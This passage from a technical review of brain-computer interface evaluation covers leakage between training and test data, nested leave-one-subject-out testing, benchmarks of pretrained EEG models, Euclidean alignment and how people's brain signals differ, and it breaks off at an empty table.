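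### Why the movement scores fell less

Testing on held-out people lowered the networks' F1 scores by 0.33 to 0.45 on the Alzheimer's task, but by only 0.01 to 0.10 on the movement task. Del Pup and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that a network that recognizes a person can infer the diagnosis, but not which of the four actions the person is performing.

Two smaller tests in the same study fit this explanation. In one, the decoder used EEG to identify which of several lights, flickering at different rates, a user was watching. EEGNet scored 97.6% under the random split and 97.8% with people held out. In the other, the network had to tell whether someone was sleep-deprived, a state that lasts for a whole recording. ShallowConvNet fell from 99.9% under the random split to 68.6% with people held out. A network can learn to recognise a recording as easily as it can recognise a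 person, so the label has to vary within a recording to prevent the shortcut.

A random split can greatly overstate a classifier's accuracy when there are few people, even if each person supplies every label. Saeb and colleagues used smartphone motion data from 30 people who each sat, stood, walked, lay down, and climbed and descended stairs, so identity did not reveal the activity. With a random split, the error was about 2% even with only two people. When the classifier was tested on people held out of training, the error was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with all 30, leaving out one at a time. People walk and sit in their own ways, and the random split gave the classifier examples of the test person's own walking. As the training data covered more people, a new person's walk was more likely to resemble one the classifier had already seen.

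### When the test person decides when training stops

Splitting by person doesn't remove every leak. A neural network trains on the same data many times, and after a while it starts to memorise that data and gets worse on everything else. Researchers therefore use early stopping: they track the network's error on a separate validation set during training and keep the version with the lowest error. In ordinary LOSO, the only data outside the training set belongs to the test person, and some studies use it for both validation and testing. These studies use the test person's labels to help choose the network they then test on that person.

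The survey's 27% figure doesn't take this problem into account. Brookshire and colleagues counted a 2020 study of adult attention deficit disorder among the 17 studies free of identity leakage, but Del Pup and colleagues cite it as an example of this misuse of the validation set.

Del Pup and colleagues left this leak in their LOSO runs on purpose and then removed it with nested LOSO. On the Parkinson's task, with 81 people, the procedure goes as follows:

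1. Set aside person A for the final test.
2. Pick person B from the other 80 as the validation person, and train on the remaining 79.
3. Stop when the error on B has not improved for 15 passes (or after 100 passes in all), and restore the weights that did best on B.
4. Score that network on A.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with each of the other 79 people in the role of B. This gives 80 scores for A, and their median is A's result.
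6. Repeat everything with each of the other people in the role of A.

This takes 81 × 80 = 6,480 trainings for one network on one task. The total across three tasks and four networks is about 101,000 trainings, which used most of the study's computing. The next table gives the median balanced accuracy across people, in percent, under LOSO and nested LOSO.

| Network | Parkinson's | Alzheimer's | Movement |
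| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ShallowConvNet | 99.4 / 88.4 | 88.2 / 63.1 | 59.0 / 53.6 |
| EEGNet | 97.8 / 76.7 | 94.4 / 60.0 | 54.1 / 52.3 |
| DeepConvNet | 100.0 / 81.7 | 90.6 / 52.4 | 58.9 / 52.4 |
| T-ResNet | 91.4 / 70.2 | 73.9 / 45.2 | 48.9 / 46.0 |

Someone choosing a network for Parkinson's by its LOSO score would pick DeepConvNet, which has a median of 100%. Under nested LOSO, its median drops to 81.7%, and ShallowConvNet scores highest at 88.4%. For Alzheimer's, EEGNet scores highest under LOSO, but ShallowConvNet does under nested LOSO. For movement, ShallowConvNet scores highest under both, by a small margin each time.

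The losses are again largest for diagnosis, probably because all of a person's windows have the same label. During training, a network may favour "healthy" at one moment and "Parkinson's" at another. Using the test person's data to choose which version to keep will tend to select one that favours that person's correct label. The shared label can also make medians on the disease tasks misleading. A useless classifier that always answered "healthy" would get every window right for the 41 healthy people and every window wrong for the 40 patients, so its median across the 81 people would be 100%. DeepConvNet was better than that, but under nested LOSO a quarter of the people had no more than 10.8% of their windows classified correctly, despite a median of 81.7%.

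Del Pup and colleagues conclude that testing without nesting favours larger networks. T-ResNet, the largest, lost the biggest share of its score on Parkinson's, and DeepConvNet did on Alzheimer's. But size can't be the whole explanation, because EEGNet lost more than the larger ShallowConvNet on both disease tasks. Del Pup and colleagues describe ShallowConvNet as the smallest network, but their own layer-by-layer listing for the Alzheimer's task gives it about 35,000 adjustable weights and EEGNet about 2,100. They ran no significance tests, because scores from overlapping training sets are not independent. ShallowConvNet's lead is therefore weaker evidence than the drop in scores under nested LOSO. On Parkinson's, for every network, nested LOSO gave a higher score than LOSO for at most two of the 81 people.

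Changing only the validation person moved a test person's score by 20 to 30 points on the movement task and sometimes from one end of the scale to the other on the disease tasks. A researcher who keeps the validation and test people separate could therefore still introduce another kind of leak by trying several validation people and reporting only the best test score. Del Pup and colleagues calculated that DeepConvNet's medians would then be 100, 99 and 64% on the three tasks, at least as high as under leaky LOSO. Nested LOSO prevents this by using every validation person and reporting the median.

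Early stopping inflates results less when a group of people, rather than one person, determines when training stops. With ten groups instead of single people, nesting lowered ShallowConvNet's median from 54.7 to 53.4% on movement and from 85.4 to 77.1% on Parkinson's, so the 85.4% quoted earlier is too high. Del Pup and colleagues recommend full nested LOSO for data sets of up to 20 people, and one test person with ten validation groups for up to 50. Above 50, they recommend ten test groups with ten validation groups each, which requires only 100 training runs.

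They also ran a limited check of which estimate is more accurate. Ten times, they set aside a tenth of the people, ran leave-N-subjects-out with and without nesting on the rest, and compared each estimate with the accuracy on the people set aside. The nested estimate was closer in ten of the twelve combinations of network and task, but usually by less than two points, with a spread larger than that. This check is a weaker reason for nesting than the obvious flaw in the non-nested method, which uses test labels to choose the network.

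### The dispute over holding out people

Saeb and colleagues draw from identity leakage the general rule that test data should relate to the training data in the same way that future data will. A tool for diagnosing new patients needs a split by person. A tool that tracks a known patient needs a split by time, with earlier records for training and later ones for testing. A tool meant for other hospitals needs a split by hospital.

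They supported the rule with a simulation in which each measurement was a sum of four parts:

y = aβ + bu + cv + dε

Here β is +1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, u is an offset specific to each person, v varies from record to record, and ε is a small background term. Raising b, which makes people differ more, greatly increased the error when the test people were held out of training, but it barely changed the error under a random split when the data included only a few people. Saeb and colleagues then tested the classifiers on ten new simulated people. The classifiers' true error was close to the estimate from held-out people and far above the estimate from the random split.

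*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains responses from two reviewers of the paper and a reply from Saeb and colleagues. One reviewer, Max Little, argues that holding out people can mislead too. Standard cross-validation assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. In a set of voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, Little found that the distribution of one feature in each person differed from its distribution in all the others combined. When a person is held out, the training data therefore lacks that person's distribution, and the classifier may fail only because part of the pattern is missing. Little also found almost no correlation between successive records from the same person, and concluded that the usual reason for keeping a person's records together did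 not apply.

The disagreement is about which people the future records will come from. As Little says, records from a fixed person can be independent. But if the person is drawn at random from a population, two records from that person are correlated whenever people differ, like the trials in the previous section. Little's model describes new records from the people already in the data. Anyone building a decoder for new people has to treat people as random draws, because a new person's records will also come from a distribution that the training data lacks. The mismatch that Little objects to is then part of what the test has to measure. Saeb and colleagues are right about the claim that a decoder works on new people without calibration, provided, as they say, that the people in the study are a random sample of the people the tool is for.

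Little's case is stronger on other claims. If the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a classifier can detect age instead of disease, and holding out people won't expose this because the held-out people have the same age gap. In the Alzheimer's experiment by Brookshire and colleagues, the patients averaged 73.9 years old and the comparison group 63.9. The gap did no harm there because the network failed on new people anyway. But if it had scored 75% on held-out people, the score wouldn't have shown whether it was detecting the disease or the age difference. Little fears that researchers will treat such a result as sound just because they split by person.

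Little's point about missing patterns is also a reason not to treat a low score as the limit of what a signal can reveal. In the smartphone data, the error on held-out people fell from 27% to about 7% as more people were added to the training data. The 27% was a fair estimate of the error for a classifier trained on one person, but not of the lowest error possible with motion sensors.

Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, agrees with Saeb and colleagues about diagnosing new patients. For predicting how a known patient's condition will change, Varoquaux would let the classifier train on that patient's earlier measurements and test it on later ones. A random split is wrong here too, because it lets the classifier use a patient's later records to predict earlier ones. Varoquaux also advises holding out 10 to 20% of the data rather than one case at a time, because such a small test set gives a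 poor measure of the error.

A useful diagnostic, suggested by Little, is to run both splits and treat a large gap as a sign that something about identity is distorting the predictions. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, an analysis of 24 minipigs with three blood samples each, calls running both best practice because the random split overestimates performance and holding out whole animals underestimates it. For a new animal, though, holding out whole animals underestimates performance only to the extent that the final model trains on a few more of them. The random split measures something different, so the two scores should not be treated as limits on the true performance, and averaging them would not give a better estimate.

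### Practice in 2025 and 2026

It is hard to say whether fewer studies now leak, because the 2024 survey and an earlier one covered different fields and used different counting rules. In 2017, Saeb and colleagues found that 28 of 62 studies using phones or wearable sensors for clinical prediction had split by record. Those studies reported a median error of 5.6%, compared with 13.0% for the ones that split by person, and other researchers cited both kinds about equally often. In the 2024 survey, a larger share, 39 of 63, had split by segment.

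Del Pup and colleagues wrote in 2025 that splits that ignore the person remained common in deep learning on EEG. Del Pup's doctoral thesis from March 2026, *Understanding Model Generalizability in Deep Learning-Based Electroencephalography Analysis*, still attributes many of the field's impressive accuracies to flawed methods. Neither work includes a new count of studies, so they can't show whether the 27% has risen.

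## Benchmarks on held-out people, with and without calibration data

Keeping the test person's data out of training shows how a decoder performs on a new user. To measure how much a few minutes of calibration would help that user, researchers have to test the same decoders on the same people with and without calibration data.

The main earlier comparison, *The largest EEG-based BCI reproducibility study for open science* (Chevallier, Carrara and colleagues, 2024), left transfer between people outside its scope. It used the MOABB software to run 30 decoding methods on 36 public data sets, three times as many as Jayaram and Barachant had covered in 2018. Testing was within-session, so every decoder had labelled data from the person it was tested on. Riemannian methods, which compare the covariance matrices of trials directly, did best, and neural networks needed a lot of data to compete. These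 results help someone choose a decoder to calibrate.

### The same nine people under both conditions

In *EEG-FM-Compass*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 12 pretrained EEG models with eight specialist baselines on 13 data sets, testing them on held-out people both with and without calibration data. A pretrained model first learns from large collections of EEG, usually without labels, for example by filling in masked stretches of signal. Researchers then fine-tune it on labelled trials of the task. The baselines (seven neural networks and one classical method suited to each task) learn only from the labelled trials.

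Under LOSO, all the labelled training trials come from other people. In what Liu and colleagues call the few-shot setting, these trials all come from the target person, and the test uses the rest of that person's data.

The nine-person competition dataset, BNCI2014001, has four imagined movements, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. For LOSO, the researchers fine-tuned on one session from each of the other eight people, a total of 2,304 labelled trials. For the few-shot setting, they used 30% of one session, or about 86 trials (about 22 per movement). At six seconds each, those trials take just under nine minutes to record, not counting breaks. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

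| Decoder | Labels from eight other people (LOSO) | Labels from the person only (few-shot) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CSP with LDA | 38.2 | 60.6 |
| TSception, a neural network | 41.6 | 58.7 |
| Conformer, a neural network | 41.6 | 57.2 |
| EEGNet | 45.0 | 50.2 |
| LaBraM, pretrained | 46.9 | 37.1 |
| BENDR, pretrained | 51.1 | 44.9 |
| CBraMod, pretrained | 53.0 | 50.3 |

The classical decoder has the lowest LOSO score in the table and the highest few-shot score. Its 38.2% is close to the 39.2% that Musienko got from the same method. CBraMod has the highest LOSO score, but it is 7.6 points below the classical decoder's score with nine minutes of the test person's own data. All three pretrained models did better with 2,304 trials from other people than with 86 from the person being tested. Liu and colleagues suggest that current pretrained models need a fairly large amount of fine-tuning data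 before they show an advantage.

One pretrained model, MIRepNet, does not fit that pattern. Its developers built it only for motor imagery and pretrained it on labelled motor-imagery recordings from seven other data sets, so it had already been trained on the same kind of task with other people. It is missing from the benchmark's main tables, but the supplementary results give its few-shot score on these nine people as a kappa of 0.511, or about 63.3% correct, which is 2.7 points above the classical decoder, CSP. Accuracy ranged from about 43 to 83% across people. A lead that small over nine people is weak evidence that MIRepNet beats CSP, and the model comes from the same university as the benchmark.

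The comparison has three limits. The benchmark reports CBraMod's LOSO score as 53.03 ± 0.22, but that margin covers only variation across three random seeds, not the choice of the nine people, which matters far more. The few-shot test includes trials from the session that supplied the calibration data, which favours the calibrated decoders. The few-shot decoders also use no labelled trials from the other eight people. A developer could use both sources by training a decoder on other people and then adjusting it to the user, as the developers of a wristband decoder did (a later section describes their tests).

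### Tasks on which strangers' data is worth more

Calibration data from the held-out person doesn't always improve the score. Each cell below gives the leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) score, then the few-shot score, which uses some labelled data from that person. The amount of labelled data and the classical method vary by task.

| Data set and task | Person's labelled data | Classical | EEGNet | CBraMod |
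| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BNCI2014004: left or right hand | 30% of a session | 73.2 / 79.2 | 76.4 / 75.5 | 75.5 / 77.4 |
| BNCI2015001: right hand or feet | 30% of a session | 56.4 / 75.9 | 63.4 / 72.1 | 63.5 / 70.3 |
| BNCI2014009: P300 speller | 10% of a session | 65.1 / 54.5 | 78.4 / 69.0 | 77.3 / 56.9 |
| Sleep-EDFx: five sleep stages | 10% of the data | 51.8 / 59.0 | 73.8 / 48.3 | 72.3 / 57.7 |
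| CHB-MIT: seizure or not | the first seizure | 69.1 / 77.7 | 77.4 / 88.5 | 74.2 / 88.5 |
| Nakanishi2015: 12 flickering lights | 80% of the data | 94.1 / 98.8 | 95.9 / 66.7 | 85.4 / 62.4 |

Calibration makes little difference on the first motor-imagery data set in the table but helps all three decoders on the second. In a P300 speller, the user watches for a chosen letter to flash, and the decoder detects the brain response that follows. All three decoders do better on this task with other people's data than with the user's own calibration data. This is likely because the response has a similar shape in most people, so other people's trials are good examples of it, and because a tenth of a session contains few flashes of the chosen letter.

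In seizure detection, by contrast, EEGNet and CBraMod were both more than ten points better at detecting a patient's later seizures after training on that patient's first one. This fits the earlier finding that seizure detectors do better when they are trained on data that includes the patient's own seizures.

"Few-shot" can refer to very different amounts of data. For the flickering lights it means 12 trials per light, which is 80% of each person's recording because there are only 15 trials per light. With that data, a classical method designed for such signals reached 98.8%, while EEGNet fell to 66.7%. A low few-shot score can therefore mean that the network needs more examples than one person can supply, even when that person's signals are easy to decode.

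CBraMod had the best average rank across all 13 data sets. EEGNet came second with about 2,000 adjustable weights, compared with CBraMod's four million, and the difference in performance between them was not statistically significant. The specialist models took most of the first places in the few-shot setting, while they and the foundation models did about equally well under LOSO.

Even when pretraining lets the user skip calibration, the developer still needs labelled recordings from other people doing the same task with the same headset. When Liu and colleagues froze CBraMod's pretrained layers and trained only the final classifier, its LOSO score on the nine-person dataset fell from 53.0% to 41.5%. Nine of the 12 pretrained models did significantly better when the team fine-tuned all their weights.

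### Four levels of access to a new person's data

Some setups fall between LOSO with no data from the test person and full calibration, and papers often report them all as LOSO. They differ in what the decoder has received when it classifies a trial. The table describes a session of n trials, X₁ to Xₙ, as the decoder classifies trial t.

| Level of access | Data from the new person | What the score predicts |
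| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Only trial t itself | The very first trial, and all later ones if the decoder never adapts |
| Unlabelled trials so far | X₁ to Xₜ | Live use with a decoder that adapts as it goes |
| Whole unlabelled session | X₁ to Xₙ | Analysis of a recording after it has ended |
| A few labelled trials | Some trials with their correct answers | Use after a short calibration |

CBraMod reached 53.0% without using any data from the held-out person. Fazli and colleagues' threshold correction used the held-out person's whole unlabelled session. Liu and colleagues describe an intermediate approach, a form of normalisation that keeps a running average of the signal and updates it with each new sample. It suits live use because it needs no future data.

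The level of access to the test person's data can matter as much as the decoder. He and Wu (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, ran CSP with LDA on the left-hand and right-hand trials of the same nine people, using one session of 144 trials from each. Under LOSO with no access, the average accuracy was 67.8%. It rose to 73.5% when they adjusted each person's signals using that person's whole unlabelled session. Both runs used the same classifier and no labels from the test person. Listing both results simply as LOSO would make the second seem to come from a better decoder.

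On another competition data set, with seven people, the same adjustment raised the average from 59.7% to 79.8%. That data set used different pairs of movements for different people, so its LOSO scores are harder to interpret, but the 20-point gain is more than twice the gap between EEGNet and CBraMod in the benchmark. A fair comparison of decoders therefore has to give each one the same access to the held-out person's data.

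He and Wu also simulated calibration. They added labelled trials from the new person, four at a time from 4 to 40, to the labelled data from the other people, and tested on the remaining trials. At each step they used only the signals and labels collected up to then. The adjustment improved accuracy for 14 of the 16 people in the two data sets, as it had with the whole unlabelled session. They did not test the decoder with only the unlabelled trials seen so far from the new person, which is what a user of a zero-calibration system would provide.

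### Euclidean alignment

The adjustment that He and Wu proposed, Euclidean alignment, rescales each person's signals so that their average covariance matrix is the same as everyone else's. Write a trial as a matrix X with one row per electrode and one column per moment in time. Its covariance matrix (up to a constant factor, and with slow drifts filtered out) is XXᵀ, with the power at each electrode on the diagonal. A person's mean covariance over n trials is

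R = (1/n) Σ XᵢXᵢᵀ

The aim is to find a matrix M that turns this mean into the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying every trial by M changes the mean covariance from R to MRMᵀ. Setting M to the inverse square root of R gives

R^(−1/2) R R^(−1/2) = I

Each aligned trial is R^(−1/2)Xᵢ. The researcher computes a separate R for each person, including the test person, without using labels, and then trains and tests any ordinary decoder on the aligned trials.

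Take two electrodes, the first over the left motor cortex and the second over the right. Person A has mean covariance diag(4, 1), meaning powers of 4 and 1 with no correlation between the electrodes. Person B has diag(1, 9). The inverse square roots are

A: diag(1/2, 1)  B: diag(1, 1/3)

Alignment therefore divides the signal at A's first electrode by two and the signal at B's second electrode by three. Power is the square of the signal, so the powers fall by factors of four and nine, and both people end up with a mean covariance of diag(1, 1).

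To see the effect on decoding, suppose left-hand and right-hand trials are equally common and have the following typical powers at the two electrodes.

| Person | Left hand, before | Right hand, before | Left hand, after | Right hand, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 and 0.5 | 2 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| B | 1.5 and 4.5 | 0.5 and 13.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 |

Since left-hand imagery weakens the rhythm on the right, a simple decoder might predict "left" whenever the first electrode has more power. Before alignment, it predicts "left" on every trial for person A and "right" on every trial for person B, so it is correct on half of each person's trials. After alignment, it is correct on all of them. The two people responded to the task in the same way and differed only in the overall strength of the signal at each electrode.

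The level of access matters because the estimate of R becomes useful only as trials accumulate. If the decoder aligns the first trial using only that trial, R is X₁X₁ᵀ and the aligned covariance is exactly I whatever movement the person imagined, so CSP has nothing to decode. A score computed with the whole session does not reflect the poor early estimates.

### What alignment cannot fix

Alignment matches people's average covariance, but people can still differ in how their signals depend on the imagined movement. Suppose a person C has the same powers as A but with the movements swapped, so that the powers are 2 and 1.5 for the left hand and 6 and 0.5 for the right. C's mean covariance is also diag(4, 1), so alignment transforms C's signals the same way as A's, and the simple decoder gets every one of C's trials wrong. No method that uses only unlabelled signals could distinguish A from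 C, because their recordings contain the same mixture of trials. He and Wu call this kind of difference concept shift and note that alignment might make it worse for some people.

Alignment also depends on how often a person imagines each movement. If person A imagines the left hand in 90% of trials, the mean covariance becomes diag(5.6, 0.6). An aligned left-hand trial then has powers of about 1.07 and 0.83 instead of 1.5 and 0.5. The first is still larger, but the gap is so small that ordinary noise would cause many left-hand trials to be misclassified. The competition recordings have equal numbers of each movement, but people steering a wheelchair may imagine some movements more often than others.

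Alignment can leave a less obvious difference between people because signals mix on their way to the scalp. Suppose everyone has the same underlying brain sources S, as many as there are electrodes and with mean covariance I, but each person's anatomy mixes them through a different matrix A, so that X = AS. The mean covariance of a person's trials is then R = AAᵀ, and an aligned trial is R^(−1/2)AS. The matrix R^(−1/2)A times its own transpose is I, so the matrix is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Alignment removes the stretching that anatomy introduced, but it can leave each person's sources rotated differently, so a spatial filter fitted to one person may still point the wrong way for another.

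Alignment also can't supply a missing signal. In the nine-person data, person 5 went from 46.5 to 50.0%, which is chance for two classes, and person 2 reached only 56.3%. Two people got worse, by 1.4 and 4.2 points, but those losses are two and six trials out of 144 and could easily be luck. He and Wu add that a few bad trials can distort R for the whole session. Liu and colleagues note that alignment mixes the electrodes' signals together, which may harm models that rely on each electrode's position.

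In their benchmark, Liu and colleagues applied alignment to only two of the pretrained models, EEGPT and MIRepNet, because only those two had used it in pretraining. This avoided a mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning, but it gave the pretrained models unequal access to the test person's signals. Even with alignment, EEGPT scored just 32.2% under LOSO on the nine-person data.

### Test people in the pretraining data

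Developers pretrain models on as many public EEG recordings as they can collect, and benchmarks draw on the same recordings. If a person's EEG was in the pretraining data, leaving that person out of fine-tuning, as LOSO does, doesn't make them new to the model.

The clearest case of overlap between pretraining and benchmark data is TUAB, a set of hospital recordings from 2,383 adults that doctors have labelled normal or abnormal. It is part of a larger Temple University Hospital archive that many developers use for pretraining. Liu and colleagues mark seven of the 12 pretrained models as having already trained on TUAB. They also mark two models for the emotion data set SEED and two for the seizure data set CHB-MIT. They mark none of the models in the main tables for the nine-person motor-imagery data.

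The overlap is more serious if pretraining used labels, because the model could then have learned the test labels. A model pretrained only to fill in masked signal was trained on the test people's recordings but not their diagnoses. This is similar to having access to the whole unlabelled session, except that the information is stored in the model's weights.

To check whether overlap between pretraining and benchmark data had affected their ranking, Liu and colleagues excluded from each pretrained model's average any data set it had been pretrained on. The top-ranked models, including CBraMod and Neuro-GPT, stayed in the same order. The TUAB scores also show no large advantage from overlap. LUNA, which had been pretrained on those recordings, scored highest at 81.9%, but Deformer, a network trained from scratch, reached 81.5%.

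This is reasonable evidence that overlap did not determine the winner, but it doesn't show how much overlap raised any individual score. Measuring that would require pretraining the same model twice, once with the test people's recordings and once without. Removing whole data sets by name would also miss anyone who appears in two data sets with different names, which is possible when one laboratory publishes several.

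Removing data sets doesn't address a subtler kind of overlap. The nine-person competition data is among the most common test sets for pretrained EEG models, and BENDR, Neuro-GPT and EEGPT were all evaluated on it. If a developer publishes whichever design does best on these nine people, that design's score is probably too high, like the best result of Lotte and colleagues, even if no model was trained on these recordings.

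### A second benchmark and a different conclusion

*OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten pretrained models on 58 tasks from 54 data sets. Its main ranking also tests on held-out people, but instead of LOSO it uses one split per run, with 80% of the people for training, 10% for validation and 10% for the final test. There were three runs, each with a different split. In a data set of nine people, 10% is about one person, so three runs test at most three people. The score on any one small data set is therefore less stable than the ranking over all 58 tasks.

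"Few-shot" also means different things in the two studies. Lu and colleagues reduced the number of labelled examples from the training people, to as little as 2%, and still tested on people who had supplied no labels. Their few-shot results show how many labels a developer needs from other people, so they aren't interchangeable with those of Liu and colleagues, which show what a decoder can do with a small amount of data from the user.

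The two benchmarks' results on pretraining conflict. When all weights were fine-tuned, nine of the ten pretrained models in OmniEEG-Bench had a better average rank than EEGNet, but EEGNet came second overall in EEG-FM-Compass. In OmniEEG-Bench, Lu and colleagues also found that larger models, and models pretrained on more data sets, tended to rank higher. In EEG-FM-Compass, Liu and colleagues found no clear relation between model size and performance.

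The findings about size conflict less than they seem to. Lu and colleagues tested frozen models with a new final classifier, while Liu and colleagues ranked models after fine-tuning all their weights, which can make up for weak pretraining. The two groups also tested different sets of models. With only ten models, it is hard to separate causes, because newer models also tended to rank higher and may differ from older ones in size, data and design. Lu and colleagues report a p-value of about one in ten million for the number of pretraining data sets, but the test's sample size is the number of tasks, not the number of models. The result shows that the same ten models rank similarly on many tasks, but not that an eleventh model would improve with more varied pretraining data.

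The disagreement about EEGNet is harder to explain because the benchmarks differ in tasks, splits and training settings. For choosing a motor-imagery decoder, the nine-person comparison is more directly useful than either overall ranking. In that comparison, a classical method with a short calibration beat every model in the main tables trained without the user's data.

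## Measurements of how people differ, and what counts as a change of population

A short calibration helps in motor imagery because other people's recordings only partly predict the user's own. The signals differ enough to identify people. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which a neural network picked the right person out of 40 in 62.6% of cases, compared with 2.5% for guessing. To judge what a test on held-out people covers, a developer needs to know which differences appear within any group of volunteers and which distinguish one group from another.

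### Anatomy, rhythms, strategy and the cap

Besides skull thickness, people differ in how their cortex is folded, according to the review *Non-Stationarity in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025). The relevant nerve cells may lie inside a fold, where scalp electrodes can't pick them up, as Thompson (2018) explains in *Critiquing the Concept of BCI Illiteracy*. Other differences come from the equipment. The cap type, the gel and a slight misalignment of the cap all affect where on the scalp a response appears, according to Kojima and Lotte (2026) in *Quantifying Event-Related (De)Synchronization Variability for Brain-Computer Interface*.

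The rhythms also differ between people. Sannelli, Vidaurre and colleagues (2019), in *A large scale screening study with a SMR-based BCI*, recorded 80 healthy beginners and chose a frequency band for each. People whose most informative frequency was near 11 Hz reached a median accuracy of 77.1% with live feedback, while those near 21.5 Hz reached 69.0%. In five people, the strongest response was over the parietal area, behind the motor cortex. The researchers suspected that these people were picturing the movement instead of imagining how it feels. But two of the people with weak control showed a parietal pattern even when they actually moved their hands, so strategy can't fully explain it.

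At least six people weakened the rhythm for only about two seconds, which was too short for many of the trials. Another five seemed to tire or lose concentration. These explanations are hypotheses that Sannelli and colleagues formed by inspecting each person's plots after the experiment.

Kojima and Lotte measured how steady each person's response was, using two public data sets with usable data from 82 and 51 people. They trained decoders on 20 people and tested them on one more, repeating this 100 times per data set. The decoders adapted to the test person using only that person's unlabelled trials up to that point. People with steadier responses were easier to decode, and most correlations between variability and accuracy were between −0.2 and −0.4. The steadiness of the training people's responses did not correlate significantly with accuracy.

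This suggests that the test person matters more than the people in the training data, but the comparison is uneven. An average over 20 training people varies much less between runs than the value for a single test person, so a modest effect of the training people would be hard to detect. The 100 runs also tested some people more than once, which makes the correlations look more certain than they are.

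People may also differ in which method suits them. Vasques, Barbaste and Oullier (2026), in *Subject-Level Heterogeneity in EEG Motor Imagery Decoding*, calibrated 864 decoding pipelines to each person and found 42 different winners among 52 people. That count is weak evidence for personal methods, because picking each person's winner at random would have produced about 50 different ones. A single pipeline, fitted separately to each person, reached 94.2% of the accuracy obtained by choosing each person's best pipeline after the fact. In a second data set of 109 people, one pipeline reached 81.8%, and a choice among 12 raised this to 90.0%. Choosing after the fact inflates the benchmark in both data sets, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck.

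### Eight people once, two people ten times

A person's signals also change from day to day. *Discrepancy between inter- and intra-subject variability* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared this variation with the differences between people, using the same equipment. Eight people came once, and two others came on ten different days. In each session the researchers fitted CSP and LDA to 120 trials, then tested the decoder live on another 120.

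Accuracy varied about as much between days for the same person as it did between people. Across the eight people, it averaged 74.6%, with a standard deviation of 17.3 points. Across the ten days, the two repeat visitors averaged 69.3% and 65.0%, with standard deviations of 15.2 and 18.7 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about four points over 120 trials, so it doesn't explain most of the spread.

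The rhythms, by contrast, varied more between people. The timing and frequency of each returning participant's response stayed similar from day to day, while the eight people's responses looked quite different from one another. Similarly, in a projection of recordings in Lopes, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), *Learning aligned EEG representations with subject-specific encoders*, two sessions from one person overlap, but those from two different people form separate clouds. The people in that figure were hand-picked, so it illustrates the gap but doesn't estimate its usual size.

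A stable rhythm didn't guarantee that an old decoder would still work. Huang and colleagues held out one person at a time, trained on the others, and got 72.6% accuracy. When they instead held out one day at a time from each of two repeat participants and trained on that person's other days, accuracy was 72.9% for one and 66.8% for the other. Training on seven other people therefore worked about as well as training on nine other days from the same person. With only two repeat participants, this is weak evidence about people in general. Huang and colleagues also cite a study of 93 people in which accuracy was much more consistent between two sessions, and suggest that their own repeat participants were still adapting to the task.

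An average over many people can hide both differences between people and changes in one person from day to day. In *EEG-MFTNet* (2026), which tests a neural network across sessions, mean accuracy stayed between 57.2 and 61.0% on four test days. But some people remained below 55%, others exceeded 90% every time, and at least one person's accuracy varied widely between days.

### People for whom decoding works poorly

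Researchers often call people who can't control an interface "BCI illiterate", or call the problem "BCI inefficiency" to avoid blaming the user. *A Neurophysiological Stratification Framework for Intermediate Motor Imagery-BCI Users* (Duan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives published rates from 6.7% to over 50%. Much of this range comes from how researchers define the problem. For example, Thompson describes a two-choice study in which 6.7% of people scored below 60%, but 48.7% scored below 70%.

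Sannelli and colleagues used a threshold of 70% accuracy, which earlier work had chosen because users began to feel in control just above it. By that standard, 32 of their 80 beginners failed. For 18 of them, the calibration recording was already too poor. Nearly all of the other 14 had usable calibration data but fell below 70% once they received live feedback.

The share also depends on how long people practise and where they are tested. *Large-Scale Assessment of a Fully Automatic Co-Adaptive Motor Imagery-Based Brain Computer Interface* tested 151 beginners with a decoder that kept adapting as they used it. In the later runs, 31% of the people in Berlin failed to exceed 70% accuracy, compared with 49% in Würzburg. A gap this large would occur by chance only about one time in fifty. Including the early runs would count some people as failures even though they had gained control by the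 end.

Researchers disagree about whether poor accuracy is due to the user or the decoder. *NeuroPath* (2026), which presents a decoder for everyday use, attributes it to some users being inherently unable to produce distinct patterns. Huang and colleagues consider the opposite proved, because some of their subjects had poor accuracy despite a strong change in rhythm. Their evidence is too weak to prove this. It comes from only eight people, and a rhythm can weaken strongly without weakening differently for the left and right hands, which is the difference a decoder has to detect.

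Thompson objects to the category itself because researchers who use it assume that people ought to be able to use a given system within the time a study allows, and then treat the mismatch as a trait of the person. Results from other tasks support this objection. *EEG dataset and OpenBMI toolbox for three BCI paradigms* reports that 30 of 54 people fell short of 70% accuracy in motor imagery in their first session, but none failed with all three types of interface tested. The other two rely on responses to flashing or flickering stimuli.

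Duan and colleagues found that failure can be limited to one hand. In their grouping of 109 people, 24.8% did well with both hands, 35.8% did poorly with both, 27.5% did well only with the left and 11.9% did well only with the right. Their clustering method always divides people into a better and a worse group for each hand, so these percentages don't measure how common each pattern naturally is. Still, the results show that a single accuracy figure can hide a usable signal.

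The strongest evidence that the limit can lie in the person comes from seven of the 80 beginners in the Berlin–Tübingen screening by Sannelli and colleagues. These seven had almost no motor rhythm at rest for a decoder to use. Even for them, the obstacle may be the scalp recording, since a rhythm generated deep in a fold of the cortex could exist without reaching the electrodes. For most of the others, a low score reflects the combination of person, task, decoder and training time, and changing any of the last three might raise it.

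### Three kinds of change

These differences can alter the data in three ways. Let x be a recorded signal and y the intended movement. Person j's trials come from a joint distribution, which can be split in two ways:

Pⱼ(x, y) = Pⱼ(x) Pⱼ(y | x) = Pⱼ(y) Pⱼ(x | y)

The vertical bar means "given". Pⱼ(y | x) is therefore the probability of each intention given the signal, which a decoder tries to learn.

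| Change | What differs | What stays fixed | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
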